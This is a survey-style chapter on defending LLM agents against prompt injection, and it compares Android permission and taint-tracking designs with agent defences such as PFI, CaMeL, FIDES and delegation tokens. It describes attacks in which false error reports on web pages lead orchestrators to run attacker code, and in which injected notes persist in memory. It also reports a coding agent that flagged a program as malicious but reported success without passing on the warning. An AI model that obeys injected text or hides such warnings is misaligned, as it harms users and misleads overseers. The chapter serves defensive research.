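Kim and colleagues tested four models from 2024 on two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which covers office work, banking and travel, attacks on the unprotected agents succeeded in 39% to 81% of tasks, depending on the model. For AgentBench OS, which involves shell commands, the researchers added an attacker modelled on an unprivileged phone app that could write only to shared storage. Attacks on the unprotected agents there succeeded in 95% to 100% of tasks. With PFI, no attacks succeeded on either benchmark. But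 the researchers counted an attack as stopped whenever PFI warned the user, so this result depends on users heeding the warnings, which would appear about 1.5 times per task on AgentDojo.

PFI also made the agents less useful. In the main comparison, an unprotected agent completed 81.4% of the AgentDojo tasks, and an agent with PFI completed 61.9%. On AgentBench OS, completion fell from 89.5% to 68.4%. Agents with PFI took 63% longer on AgentDojo and more than three times as long on AgentBench OS. Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks that only the unprotected agents completed. In about three quarters of them, the model misused the labels or wrote a poor query for the untrusted agent, so newer models might fail fewer tasks under PFI.

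Some of the loss comes from the separation itself, because a privileged agent that never sees untrusted text cannot decide what to do based on it. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) gives the example of an agent that fixes software bugs and has to know what users have reported. The paper proposes letting the quarantined agent pass on data, but only of approved types.

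### Checking each action instead

Other recent systems let an agent keep its tools but check each call. *ToolFence* (2026) has a model translate the user's request into a list of permitted tools, effects and sources for each argument, and conventional code then checks every call against the list. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also derives an agent's authority from the user's request and checks each call just before it runs. CSAgent uses rules prepared in advance that state when an app's functions may run (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*).

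| System | Results against attacks | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|
| PFI | Success rate fell to 0% on both benchmarks | About 20 percentage points |
| ToolFence | Success rate fell from 21.2% to 0% on AgentDojo | 2.0 percentage points |
| PACE | Lowest or joint lowest success rate in 76 of 79 comparisons | At most 3 points |
| CSAgent | Blocked more than 99.36% of attacks | 9.33% |

The researchers used different models, tasks and attacks, so the systems can't be ranked from the table. The table does suggest that checking individual calls can be much less burdensome than keeping all untrusted text away from the main agent. But these checks also rely more on judgment; for example, a model may have to translate the user's request correctly.

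*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) comes closest to IPC Inspection. The system allows an action only if everyone whose information influenced the action has permission to perform it. In one example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status from Ben's report. The agent can do this only if Ava and Ben both have permission to update the record. Like IPC Inspection, Conflux takes the intersection of permissions, but it does so for each action instead of permanently reducing the agent's permissions.

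An agent can still lose more and more permissions as it reads. If it keeps everything it has read in one context, a cautious record has to list every author as an influence on all later actions. The agent therefore has more permissions for Ava's other jobs if it finishes them before opening Ben's report, just as C kept more permissions when B contacted it before hearing from A.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt proved that this rule prevents privilege escalation, assuming, among other things, that the record of influences is complete. They make no claim about usefulness. Their AgentDojo runs involved only reading data, so they did not test whether Conflux blocks harmful actions. The rule also relies on an organisation's existing list of who may do what, and a restaurant and its supplier would not have a common list.

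### Requests that wait in memory

Felt and colleagues noticed that a deputy can get around IPC Inspection by storing a request and carrying it out later, when it has its full permissions again. In their prototype, all instances of an app shared the same files, so an instance with reduced permissions could leave a request for the main one. They were not concerned about malicious deputies, which could misuse their permissions directly, and they expected honest apps to store requests rarely.

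Agents with persistent memory routinely store information for later. Suppose a supplier's message leads the restaurant's agent to save a note about how to handle future orders. The agent may have had few tools when it wrote the note, but the next morning it starts a new session with all of them, reads the note and follows it. The developer could keep the agent's permissions reduced for as long as the memory lasts, but the agent would then be a singleton that never exits and would lose tools with every untrusted message. Erasing the context avoids both problems, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that this also makes the agent less useful.

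Christodorescu and colleagues include an attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory among their case studies. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) measured a related problem, in which a memory system keeps returning a revoked policy. In its tests, nine models had decoy tools and a guardrail that refused dangerous shell commands. The models still invoked a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 trials (17.2%), and in seven the secret reached a report or an outgoing channel. The result shows that blocking some commands does not make an old memory entry harmless, although the trials did not involve requests saved by an agent with reduced permissions.

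Dongol found a similar gap in the defense of withdrawing tools. If an injection can run a whole program and its changes to the agent's memory persist, it can overwrite a value that the agent will later send as part of its plan. The attacker then gets the data without any forbidden calls.

One remedy is to store each entry's origin with it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) argues that marks on sensitive data must persist across sessions, and marks on untrusted data would have to persist too. Conflux already records who contributed to each piece of data. If that record is kept in memory, the note about future orders still carries the supplier's name the next morning, and the agent can't use the note to do anything the supplier isn't permitted to do.

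## Replies that carry instructions

Besides stored requests, IPC Inspection has another gap, which Felt and colleagues left on purpose. An app keeps all its permissions when it reads a reply, even if the app that sent the reply has fewer.

### False responses on Android

An app that sends an intent may be waiting for a result. If an attacker's activity or service intercepts the intent, the attacker can return a false result, which Chin and colleagues call a false response attack. For example, a fake screen can report that it has removed an app when the app is still there. Some senders also give a service functions to call later, known as callbacks, and an attacker might be able to misuse them. With an ordered broadcast, the final result goes back to the sender, so one malicious receiver can mislead the sender as well as the receivers after it.

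Keeping components private does not prevent this, because the victim asked for the reply. Chin and colleagues advise developers to check that a result is valid and that it comes from the component they expected. An explicit intent largely ensures that the expected component replies, but that component can still send a bad result.

### Why IPC Inspection exempted replies

Felt and colleagues knew that a privileged app could ask an unprivileged one for something, receive a malicious value and act on it. They accepted the risk because they considered such attacks uncommon, and because a defence would have broken ordinary apps.

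After the barcode scanner identified a beer, Beer Cloud, the app for finding bars, sent the beer's name and the user's location to its server, which returned the addresses of nearby bars. The scanner didn't have location permission. If Beer Cloud had lost every permission the scanner lacked as soon as it read the barcode, it could not have sent the location, and the search would have failed. ScrobbleDroid would also have lost a permission just by asking the music player which songs the user had heard.

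Such losses would have been common, because two Android apps often each have a permission that the other lacks. A rule that applied in both directions would then have made each app lose that permission. Felt and colleagues therefore reduced both apps' permissions only when a continuous two-way stream connected them, through which either could make requests.

The exemption did little harm in Beer Cloud's case because the app only looked the barcode up. A malicious scanner could have sent the user to a bar with the wrong beer. But unless the app had a bug, a barcode could not have changed Beer Cloud's task, just as a street name could not have changed the map app's.

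### Hijacking an orchestrator through a report

An orchestrator reads a reply to decide what to do next, so an agent with few permissions can try to steer a more powerful one by answering its question. The supplier's agent cannot open the restaurant's inventory, but it can put instructions in a reply about tomatoes, and the restaurant's agent, which has access to the inventory, will read them.

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested a version of this attack in which every agent was honest. The attacker controlled only a file or web page that the user asked the system to open, and its contents imitated an error report. A successful attack went as follows:

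1. The orchestrator asked a sub-agent to open the page.
2. The sub-agent read the false error and reported it as the outcome of its task.
3. The orchestrator looked for a way around the error, as it would have done with a real one, and called an agent that could run code.
4. That agent ran the attacker's program.

Triedman and colleagues distinguish between the data that agents produce and the metadata they use to coordinate, such as error messages and progress reports. Orchestrators rely on metadata to choose the next agent. In this attack, the orchestrator treats the contents of a web page as metadata, which it receives from a sub-agent it has good reason to trust.

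The researchers tested five orchestrators from three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT), with up to four models each and 60 attempts per combination. Attacks from a web page succeeded 45% to 64% of the time on average, depending on the orchestrator. These averages are approximate, since the paper gives 58% for one orchestrator even though all four of its models scored at least 60%. Three older prompt injection templates, which did not imitate errors, worked in at most 1% of attempts.

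GPT-4o's tendency to refuse malicious requests did little to protect the systems built on it. When the researchers asked the model directly to run a malicious program of this kind, it refused 72% of the time and never ran one. When the request came through a false error on a web page, systems built on GPT-4o ran the program in 58% to 90% of attempts. The requests also differed in content, since the direct one was plainly malicious and the false error gave a plausible reason to run the program, but an attacker can supply such a reason too.

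In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote a warning beside it, but then reported success without passing the warning to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then told the coding agent to run the program.

### Longer conversations and newer models

Triedman and colleagues' attack needed a single report, but A2A also allows long exchanges in which both agents remember earlier messages. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described how a malicious remote agent can hide instructions among normal requests and responses in such a session, a technique it called agent session smuggling. eSecurity Planet's *When AI Agents Go Rogue* explains that the attack depends on this memory, because the attacker could not build on earlier messages if the system treated each exchange as new.

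An A2A session is more like the two-way stream that Felt and colleagues describe than Beer Cloud's single request to the scanner. Under Felt and colleagues' rules, both agents should therefore lose permissions. The exemption for replies would not cover such a session even on Android.

The models in Triedman and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now old. Mao and colleagues' experiment with model-family labels and the tests of false facts in Codex, both from 2026, suggest that newer orchestrators still accept claims from their sub-agents too readily. But neither repeated the false-error attack, so the rates of 45% to 64% may not hold for current models.

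### TaintDroid: following data through a phone

If any reply may contain an instruction, a system needs to record which of its data came from replies. Taint tracking does this by labeling data at a source, copying the label to anything a program derives from that data, and checking for labels at a sink, a point where the data could do harm.

Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2014), in *TaintDroid*, describe a version of Android that tracks private data in this way. They first presented the system in 2010. Suppose an app asks for the phone's location:

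1. TaintDroid labels the value as location data. Every variable has a 32-bit tag, with one bit for each kind of private data, so the system can distinguish 32 kinds.
2. If the app calculates something from the location, the result gets the same label.
3. If the app sends the result to another app, TaintDroid labels the whole message, and then everything that the second app reads from it. Files keep their labels too.
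4. If either app sends labelled data over the network, TaintDroid records the label, the app and the destination.

TaintDroid records the transfer but does not block it. Earlier systems followed data through every processor instruction, which made programs 2 to 20 times slower. TaintDroid tracked data mostly at the level of variables and messages. It slowed a demanding calculation by less than 32%, and users of ordinary interactive apps would hardly have noticed a delay.

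Enck and colleagues ran 30 popular apps on TaintDroid in 2010. Fifteen sent the user's location to advertising servers, and seven collected the phone's device ID, in some cases with the phone number and the SIM card's serial number. In all, 20 of the 30 used private data suspiciously. Two years later, 20 of the original 30 apps still existed, and a similar share of those used private data suspiciously.

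TaintDroid misses implicit flows. For example, an app could check whether the phone is in Paris and, if it is, send the word "yes" to a server. The word reveals the location, but it has no label because the app did not copy it from the location data.

### Why Felt and colleagues rejected taint tracking

Taint tracking can also label data that comes from an untrusted source, instead of data that must not leak. Felt and colleagues considered using it this way against permission re-delegation. Android would have labelled everything in a requester's message, and a labelled call to a protected function would have shown that the deputy was acting for someone else.

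But a request can trigger a protected call without supplying any data for it, because some functions take no arguments and some apps act on a message without reading its contents. The system would therefore also have had to track implicit flows, labelling every action that resulted from a decision based on the message. Felt and colleagues expected this to make programs more than ten times slower if it had to work for apps in any programming language. They also expected "taint explosion", in which labels spread to so much of the program that the system blocks harmless actions. IPC Inspection avoided both problems by tracking messages between apps and ignoring what happened inside each app.

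The slowdown matters much less for agents, because software outside the model updates labels only when the agent calls a model or a tool, which takes little time compared with running the model. Taint explosion is worse, however, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context a language model used, whereas a program's code shows which variables go into a calculation. As with Conflux, a cautious system must therefore assume that everything in the context influenced the output, so a single untrusted email makes all later output untrusted. Some researchers try to identify the messages that influenced an answer and run the model again with only those, but the systems below mostly keep untrusted text away from the main model.

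### Labels on a tool call

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out how labels can govern an agent's tool calls. Information-flow control is the general name for rules about where labelled data may go. Their system uses two kinds of label:

- An integrity label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Anything derived from both is untrusted.
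- A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read a summary of both, since {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

A tool call has one label for the decision to make the call and another for each argument. Before the call runs, conventional code compares these labels with the tool's policy. A tool with serious consequences may run only if the decision was trusted. A tool that sends data out may run if everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it. Some tools must meet both conditions, and others only one.

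If an untrusted reply leads the model to call a tool that takes no arguments, the policy can still block the call because the decision to make it is labeled untrusted. This is the case that added so much overhead to taint tracking on Android.

Costa and colleagues prove a more limited guarantee for secrets. Their system can stop an agent from copying private data to the wrong place, but someone who can watch which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the data from those choices. TaintDroid has the same gap. To close it, the system would have to forbid almost all publicly visible actions after the agent had read something private, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive.

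### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is a strict version of the dual LLM pattern. Its privileged model writes the whole plan in advance, as a short program based only on the user's request, and leaves any untrusted text to the quarantined model. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that a custom interpreter runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before every tool call. CaMeL blocks any call that would send data somewhere the policy doesn't allow.

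A false error report could not add a step to CaMeL's plan, because the model that writes the plan never receives the report. For the same reason, CaMeL cannot change the plan in response to a real error or anything else that comes up while the plan runs.

Ji and colleagues found that fixing the order of tool calls alone does not protect their arguments, which may still come from untrusted text. Label-based policies address this by checking each argument separately. For example, the policy for sending a message can require a trusted recipient but allow the body to contain text from the web. If the user wants the agent to take the recipient's address from an incoming message, the system has to refuse or ask the user to confirm the address. An argument is protected only if someone has written a policy for it.

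According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo and completed a comparable share of tasks. But in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put the loss for systems of this kind, including CaMeL, at up to 30% of completed tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the restricted form of Python used for the plans, because its flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove in advance where data will go. The paper proposes a simpler language designed for security.

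### FIDES: reading only what the plan needs

Costa and colleagues' own system, FIDES, lets the planner react to what it finds. When a tool returns data that is less trusted than the planner's context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and hides the text from the planner, as PFI does. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also open the variable, but doing so makes its context untrusted, and the policies then block many later actions.

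There is an option between these two. Suppose the restaurant's agent has received the supplier's reply about tomatoes:

1. FIDES stores the reply in a variable.
2. The planner has a quarantined model check whether the supplier offers a substitute, and restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The planner reads the answer. This is untrusted information, but it amounts to a single bit, which is too little to hold an instruction, so a policy may still allow the planner to act.
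4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model copies the product and price into a new variable, and the planner passes this to the ordering tool.

The supplier can still lie about the price or trick the quarantined model into answering yes. Either would be a false response of the kind Chin and colleagues described, and it can cost the restaurant money. But the reply can no longer change the task of the restaurant's agent, so the agent is roughly as safe as Beer Cloud was with its barcode.

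Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policies switched off, and never with them on. The 21 succeeded because, without the policies, the planner could still open a variable and follow the instructions in it.

AgentDojo still counted three successful attacks against the full system, but Costa and colleagues rejected these after reading the records. Across the systems they tested, they excluded cases in which a policy had blocked the tool, the attacker achieved something the policies allowed, or the attack only altered some text. Their count of zero therefore means that no attack broke the policies. They had also labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use. A company would have to decide for itself which data to trust, and the experiment does not show what happens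 when it gets this wrong.

The policies were expensive in completed tasks, as the results without any attack show.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with labels and policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The middle column shows the effect of taint explosion. The ordinary agent could do little after reading something untrusted. Hiding text in variables recovered some of the lost performance, except in travel, where the policies already allowed most tools and GPT-4o struggled with the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

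A better model cannot recover all of the loss. In over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right action depends on what the agent reads. For example, the user may ask it to open a file and carry out the instructions there. The policies block this by design, since the agent cannot know whether the file's author had the user's interests in mind. (The tests did not include the restriction to yes-or-no answers, which might have helped with some of these tasks.)

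### Fewer approvals instead of fewer tasks

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that such comparisons make labels look worse than they are. The ordinary agent in the table acts without supervision, whereas many products ask the user to approve every action with consequences. Labels can reduce these requests, because the system has to ask only when a call breaks a policy.

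Prudentia is a planner built on top of FIDES. It is given the policies and must justify opening a variable before doing so. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of a single action. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten tool calls. With o3-mini, the results on AgentDojo were as follows.

| Agent | Approvals needed for the tasks it completed | Tasks completed with no approval |
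|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, asking before every action with consequences | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

On WASP, a test for agents that operate a browser, injected text diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website. Prudentia blocked every attack, needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks. WASP suits this defence unusually well because its tasks are posting a comment or voting for a post, and the agent can do both without reading untrusted text.

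Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would approve harmless actions and reject harmful ones, but did not test this with people. They also assumed, as Costa and colleagues did, that the tools and their descriptions could be trusted. A malicious MCP server could therefore still mislead the planner through a tool description.

AgentDojo and WASP do not test how an orchestrator handles reports from its sub-agents, but the same rules should apply there. If a sub-agent's report kept the label of the web page it had read, a policy could stop the orchestrator from running code in response to the report. But a report of a real error would have the same label, so the orchestrator could no longer recover from errors on its own, which Triedman and colleagues describe as much of the value of such systems. Beer Cloud would have faced the same choice if Felt and colleagues had not exempted replies.

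### AOHP: taint tracking returns to Android

*AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to phones. It presents the Android Open Harness Project, a version of Android modified for AI agents, with taint tracking that builds on TaintDroid. Like TaintDroid, the system labels private data, such as card numbers and home addresses. It does so wherever the agent might encounter the data, including app screens, files, notifications and the agent's memory. App developers can mark sensitive fields, and detection rules identify the rest.

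AOHP goes further than TaintDroid by keeping the data from the agent. It stores a card number in a vault and gives the agent a placeholder that reveals only that this is a payment card. To pay, the agent submits the placeholder to a trusted part of the system, which checks the policy, asks the user if necessary and fills in the number. The label follows the number through any copying or reformatting. AOHP checks the label again before the data leaves the phone and can block the transfer, which TaintDroid would only have recorded.

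The evidence for this protection is thin. Zhao and colleagues built a payment app with its sensitive fields already marked and checked five kinds of behaviour, such as whether the agent saw placeholders instead of account details and whether a payment required consent. AOHP passed all five. The checks show that the mechanism works on an app designed for it, but they did not test how well the detection rules find private data in other apps or how well the system resists a determined attacker.

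The usefulness results look much better than those for FIDES. On 30 tasks in real apps, the average completion rate was 75.56% on AOHP and 54.44% on ordinary Android. But AOHP also gives agents simpler descriptions of the screen, direct access to files and a record of notifications, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to these features. They did not measure the effect of the security features separately.

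AOHP labels private data but not untrustworthy text, so it protects against a different danger from the one in Triedman and colleagues' experiment. A false reply can still persuade the agent to attempt a payment, but the attacker would not learn the card number, and the user would have to consent before any money moved.

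## Recording who asked and passing on limited authority

Quire, a modified version of Android from 2011, follows requests through a system, whereas taint tracking follows data. It labels a message with the list of apps that led to it, so a deputy or a system service can check which apps a request came through.

### Quire's list of callers

Dietz, Shekhar and colleagues, in *Quire*, give the example of a malicious app that wants the phone's location but has no permission to read it:

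1. The malicious app calls a mapping app that has the permission. Android supplies the caller's identity, so the malicious app can't pose as another app.
2. The mapping app asks the phone's location service for the position. Quire's code adds the malicious app to the list of callers in this request.
3. The location service receives the list and checks whether every app on it may use GPS. The malicious app may not, so the service refuses.

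The mapping app's developer doesn't have to realise that the function is dangerous. As in IPC Inspection, a request succeeds only if every app in the chain has the permission. But Quire applies this limit to each request separately, so the mapping app keeps its permissions for its other work and Android doesn't have to start a new instance of it.

Quire also lets a deputy use its own authority on purpose. The deputy leaves the earlier callers off the list, so the location service checks only the deputy. Beer Cloud's barcode scanner could have opened the camera this way after asking the user, and Beer Cloud would not have needed camera permission.

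An app can add invented names to the list of earlier callers, but Dietz and colleagues tolerate this because an extra name can only remove permissions. An app can also save the list with a request it plans to carry out later. For honest apps, this fixes the flaw that let stored requests escape IPC Inspection.

Quire refuses the request before any app reads the location, whereas TaintDroid allows the read and then tracks where the data goes. Quire can therefore miss a leak that TaintDroid would catch. If the mapping app already has the location in memory, it can hand over the data without contacting the location service, so Quire's check never runs.

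### What Quire cost and whom it protected

On a Nexus One phone, the list of callers added about 70 microseconds to a call between two apps, which made an otherwise empty call 21% slower. With ten apps in the chain, it added about a millisecond, which no user would notice.

Quire can also protect the contents of a request. Suppose a game sells an extra level through a separate payment app. The game signs a purchase order, and the payment app shows the price to the user and forwards the order. The payment company's server then receives the signed order and the names of both apps, confirmed by the phone's operating system. The payment app can't change the price without invalidating the signature. Signing took 20 microseconds plus 15 per kilobyte. Verification took longer, at 556 microseconds plus 96 per kilobyte, mostly because the app had to call a system service.

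The main objection to Quire is that it protects only the deputies that use it. In the prototype, developers had to mark each function that should receive the list and then recompile the app. A developer who has exposed a function by accident is unlikely to mark it. Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that IPC Inspection needs no such changes, and say that a finished version of Quire would pass the list along with every call. Even then, a careless developer could let the deputy act on its own authority when it should use the caller's. A malicious deputy could do so deliberately, but Quire was only meant to help honest apps.

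### Pending intents

A pending intent lets an app lend its own rights to the recipient of a message. Android Developers' *Pending intents* defines a pending intent as a reference to a token that Android keeps. The holder of the reference can trigger a predefined action on behalf of the app that created it, even if that app is no longer running.

Apps most commonly use pending intents in notifications. For example, a weather app creates a pending intent that opens tomorrow's forecast and attaches it to a notification. When the user taps the notification, Android opens the forecast as if the weather app had made the request.

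Each pending intent contains an ordinary intent. If the creator leaves some of the ordinary intent's fields blank, the holder may be able to fill them in, and Android then runs the completed intent under the creator's name and permissions. *PIAnalyzer* (Groß, Tiwari and Hammer, 2018) describes a severe case in Android 4. The Settings app gave out a pending intent containing a blank intent, which any installed app could use to act with system privileges, for example to erase the phone. Google fixed this in Android 5.0, but 17.4% of Android devices were still running version 4 in February 2018.

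Groß and colleagues used a tool to search 1,000 random apps from Google's store for pending intents that named no recipient. They found that 435 of the apps had at least one. In total, they found 1,358 insecure uses, 70 of them severe. They checked ten of the tool's reports by hand, and nine were correct.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PITracker*, define the flaw more precisely. An attacker can exploit a pending intent if three conditions hold:

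- the creator left changeable fields blank;
- another app can get hold of the pending intent;
- the creator did not mark it as immutable.

An attacker can obtain a pending intent by intercepting an implicit intent that contains it, or by running a service that reads notifications. According to Zhang and colleagues, the earlier study overlooked notifications. Their tool found 2,939 potential threats in 10,000 apps from third-party stores and 214 in 1,412 apps preinstalled on phones. They reported 11 exploitable flaws in the preinstalled apps, and the five manufacturers confirmed them all. They also counted 72 flaws involving pending intents in the CVE database for 2020 and 2021.

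Google tightened the rules in stages. Since Android 6, developers have been able to mark a pending intent as immutable. Another setting makes it work only once, so an attacker can't repeat an action such as a payment. Kony's *Android 12 Behavioral Changes*, documentation for an app-building platform, notes that apps written for Android 12 must state whether a pending intent is mutable. In apps written for Android 14, the system raises an error if a mutable pending intent names neither an app nor a component, according to Android Developers. An app that triggers another app's pending intent also no longer lends it the right to open screens from the background, unless the triggering app opts in.

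Google handled pending intents much as it handled exported components. It first gave developers a safe option, then required them to choose, and for pending intents it eventually removed the most dangerous option. Android Developers' *Android intent and component security best practices* now tells developers never to create a pending intent that is both implicit and mutable.

### URI grants

Android can also lend access to a single piece of content. When a photo app shares a picture with a mail app, the intent contains the picture's address, called a URI, and can include a flag that grants permission to read the picture. The mail app then needs no access to the user's other photos. A URI grant resembles Hardy's capabilities, which identify a file and carry the right to use it.

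CommonsWare's *Granting Permissions on a Uri in an Intent Extra* (2016) explains that the right goes to whichever activity handles the intent. A malicious app that intercepts the intent gets access to the picture. But the grant limits the damage to the content it covers, whereas someone who obtained the blank pending intent from Settings could do almost anything.

Android still grants some of these rights automatically. In Android 17, an app that receives shared content gets permission to read and change it, though a mail app has no obvious need to change the original photo. The same applies when an app asks another to take a picture. Android Developers announce that this will change in Android 18, and recommend that apps explicitly grant any necessary rights.

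### Tokens that lose scope at each hop

Agents from different companies have no common operating system to keep a list of callers or look up a pending intent. Several proposals therefore attach signed evidence of authority to the request. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues called for "authenticated delegation", in which an agent acts under verifiable authority that a user has granted for a limited purpose. SAGA, a security architecture from 2026, authenticates agents and enforces rules about which of them may communicate.

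*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes the kinds of token that could carry such authority. With OAuth Token Exchange, an agent trades its token for a new one that records whom the next agent will act for. Any holder of a Macaroon or Biscuit token can add restrictions to it but can't remove them. Other standards tie a token to a particular program, so a thief can't use it elsewhere.

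Suppose that, in the tomato order example, the owner authorises the restaurant's agent to buy supplies. That agent uses an ordering agent, which uses a payment agent, so the request makes two hops.

| | Who holds the token | What it permits | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's grant | Restaurant's agent | Read the stock; order from three suppliers; pay up to $200 | This evening |
| After the first hop | Ordering agent | Order tomatoes from one supplier; pay up to $50 | In 30 minutes |
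| After the second hop | Payment agent | Pay that supplier up to $50 for this order | In 5 minutes |

At each hop, the delegating agent presents its token to a broker, a program that issues and checks tokens. The broker confirms that the token belongs to that agent and issues a narrower token for the next agent. If S₀, S₁ and S₂ are the sets of actions permitted in the three rows, then S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀.

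If a forged invoice leads the payment agent to try to send $500, or to pay a stranger, the broker blocks the payment. The restaurant's agent could still make other purchases, because narrowing the copies doesn't change its own token. Unlike under IPC Inspection, the recipient gets only the authority the sender chooses to lend.

The broker guarantees that a token's scope never grows, but letting the delegating agent decide how far to reduce it is also a weakness. If an attacker has taken over the ordering agent through injected text, that agent can pass on all of its authority.

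### Delegation Without Trust

Dantuluri and Sundi judge agent systems by what happens after an attacker has taken complete control of a model's output. They consider four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that obtains permissions its task doesn't need, and a compromised sub-agent with too much authority. They derive eight requirements from these threats. For example, each hop must be traceable to a person's grant of authority and may only narrow that authority, a stolen token must be useless elsewhere, and software outside the model must make the decisions.

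They checked four widely used frameworks against these requirements. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the requirements by default and leave such protection to the developer. MCP did better because it ties each token to one server and supports short token lifetimes, but it can't narrow authority from one agent to the next. None of the nine existing standards they examined met all eight requirements either.

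A system that uses these standards can still be insecure. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of live MCP servers in which all 119 tested servers that used OAuth had at least one authentication flaw.

To show that the existing techniques can work together, they wrote a broker in about 160 lines of Python. It blocked their test attack for each of the four threats, withstood 11 attacks on its own design and rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens. They also simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker controlled a sub-agent in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. The sub-agent could perform all of them with an ordinary unrestricted token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. Checking a token took about 2.6 microseconds and issuing a new one about 5.4, far less time than running a model takes.

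The figure of 1.5 mostly reflects how little the researchers delegated in their simulation. It confirms that the broker enforces a narrow scope, but companies would have to find scopes that are equally narrow yet let their agents finish real work. The researchers tested the broker without a live model and have not built it into any of the frameworks. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and have not released the broker's code.

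The broker can stop an agent from exceeding its grant, but it doesn't prevent every confused deputy attack, because it will approve actions the attacker wants if the grant allows them.

### When the attacker has the signing key

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* tests signed tokens against an attacker who can produce them. In its four-agent system, a Supervisor passes each task to a Researcher, a Validator approves or rejects the proposed action, and an Executor carries it out on a database of emails. The Executor requires a single-use signed token valid only for that task, and separate code checks whether a policy permits the action.

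The researchers ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, with three random seeds each. In one attack, a program replaced the Validator and forged its approvals. Every unsafe action went ahead with both checks off, and none did with both on, although the attacker still controlled the Validator.

The researchers then gave the attacker the signing key and tested the two checks separately, with one seed. The policy check alone stopped every attack, while the token alone stopped none. They conclude that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". The experiment didn't measure how much the token helps against an attacker without the key, which is the case the token is designed for.

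The main tests were easy for the policy check because the researchers derived the policy from the same labels that defined which tasks were unsafe, so it could hardly be wrong. A second policy, written by hand without those labels, also blocked every unsafe action. But the same group wrote both the policy and the tasks, and a company would have to write its rules without knowing what agents will ask for.

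A second attack hid a forged approval in a document that the Researcher retrieved. It never led to an unsafe action, even with both checks off. But the Validator took the forged approval as a warning sign and also rejected 59.3% of legitimate tasks with the checks off and 49.1% with them on. The researchers attribute the difference to chance, since the checks come after the Validator. Adding a model that removed such claims before the Validator read them reduced rejections of legitimate tasks to 7.4%. The forged approvals were conspicuous, so a subtler attacker might do better.

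### A signed history of every hop

Laws and colleagues study systems with no orchestrator. Each agent does the part of a task that it can and passes the rest to another agent of its choice. No agent sees the whole plan, so a malicious one can change the task on the way and leave little evidence.

In their defence, every agent signs a record of what it received and passed on. The message at step i is

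mᵢ = (task ID, time, i, deadline, sender, recipient, result, remaining work, allowed agents, H(mᵢ₋₁)).

H is a hash function, which turns a message into a short fingerprint that no other message can feasibly match. The sender signs H(mᵢ) and forwards the message with all the earlier ones. If someone alters or removes an earlier message, the fingerprint in the next message no longer matches. The user signs the first message, which fixes the original task, the deadline and the agents that may take part.

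The recipient can check the whole chain before it starts work. Laws and colleagues found the added time negligible compared with running the models. If the user suspects a problem afterwards, an auditor checks the chain again and then uses a language model to look for suspicious behaviour in the messages.

They tested this with four agents, one of them malicious, on 20 tasks from HiddenBench, which divides the necessary facts among the agents. They ran each task five times. The table shows some of the results with GPT-6.1-Sol, counting only runs in which the task reached the malicious agent.

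| What the malicious agent did | Effect without the defence | How often the defence identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the user a false answer | Wrong result in 100% of runs | 100% |
| Passed on a false intermediate result | Wrong result in 46% | 83% |
| Rewrote the user's task | Wrong result in 100% | 100%, as one of two suspects |
| Asked another agent for its memories | 94% of the relevant memories leaked | 100% |
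| Always chose the least capable agent next | Task took 2.7 times as long | 92% |

Across all 13 attacks, the defence identified the malicious agent 98% of the time. Its precision was lower, at 83%, because a broken signature or link shows only that one of two neighbouring agents is at fault. The sender may have sent a bad message, or the recipient may be falsely accusing it.

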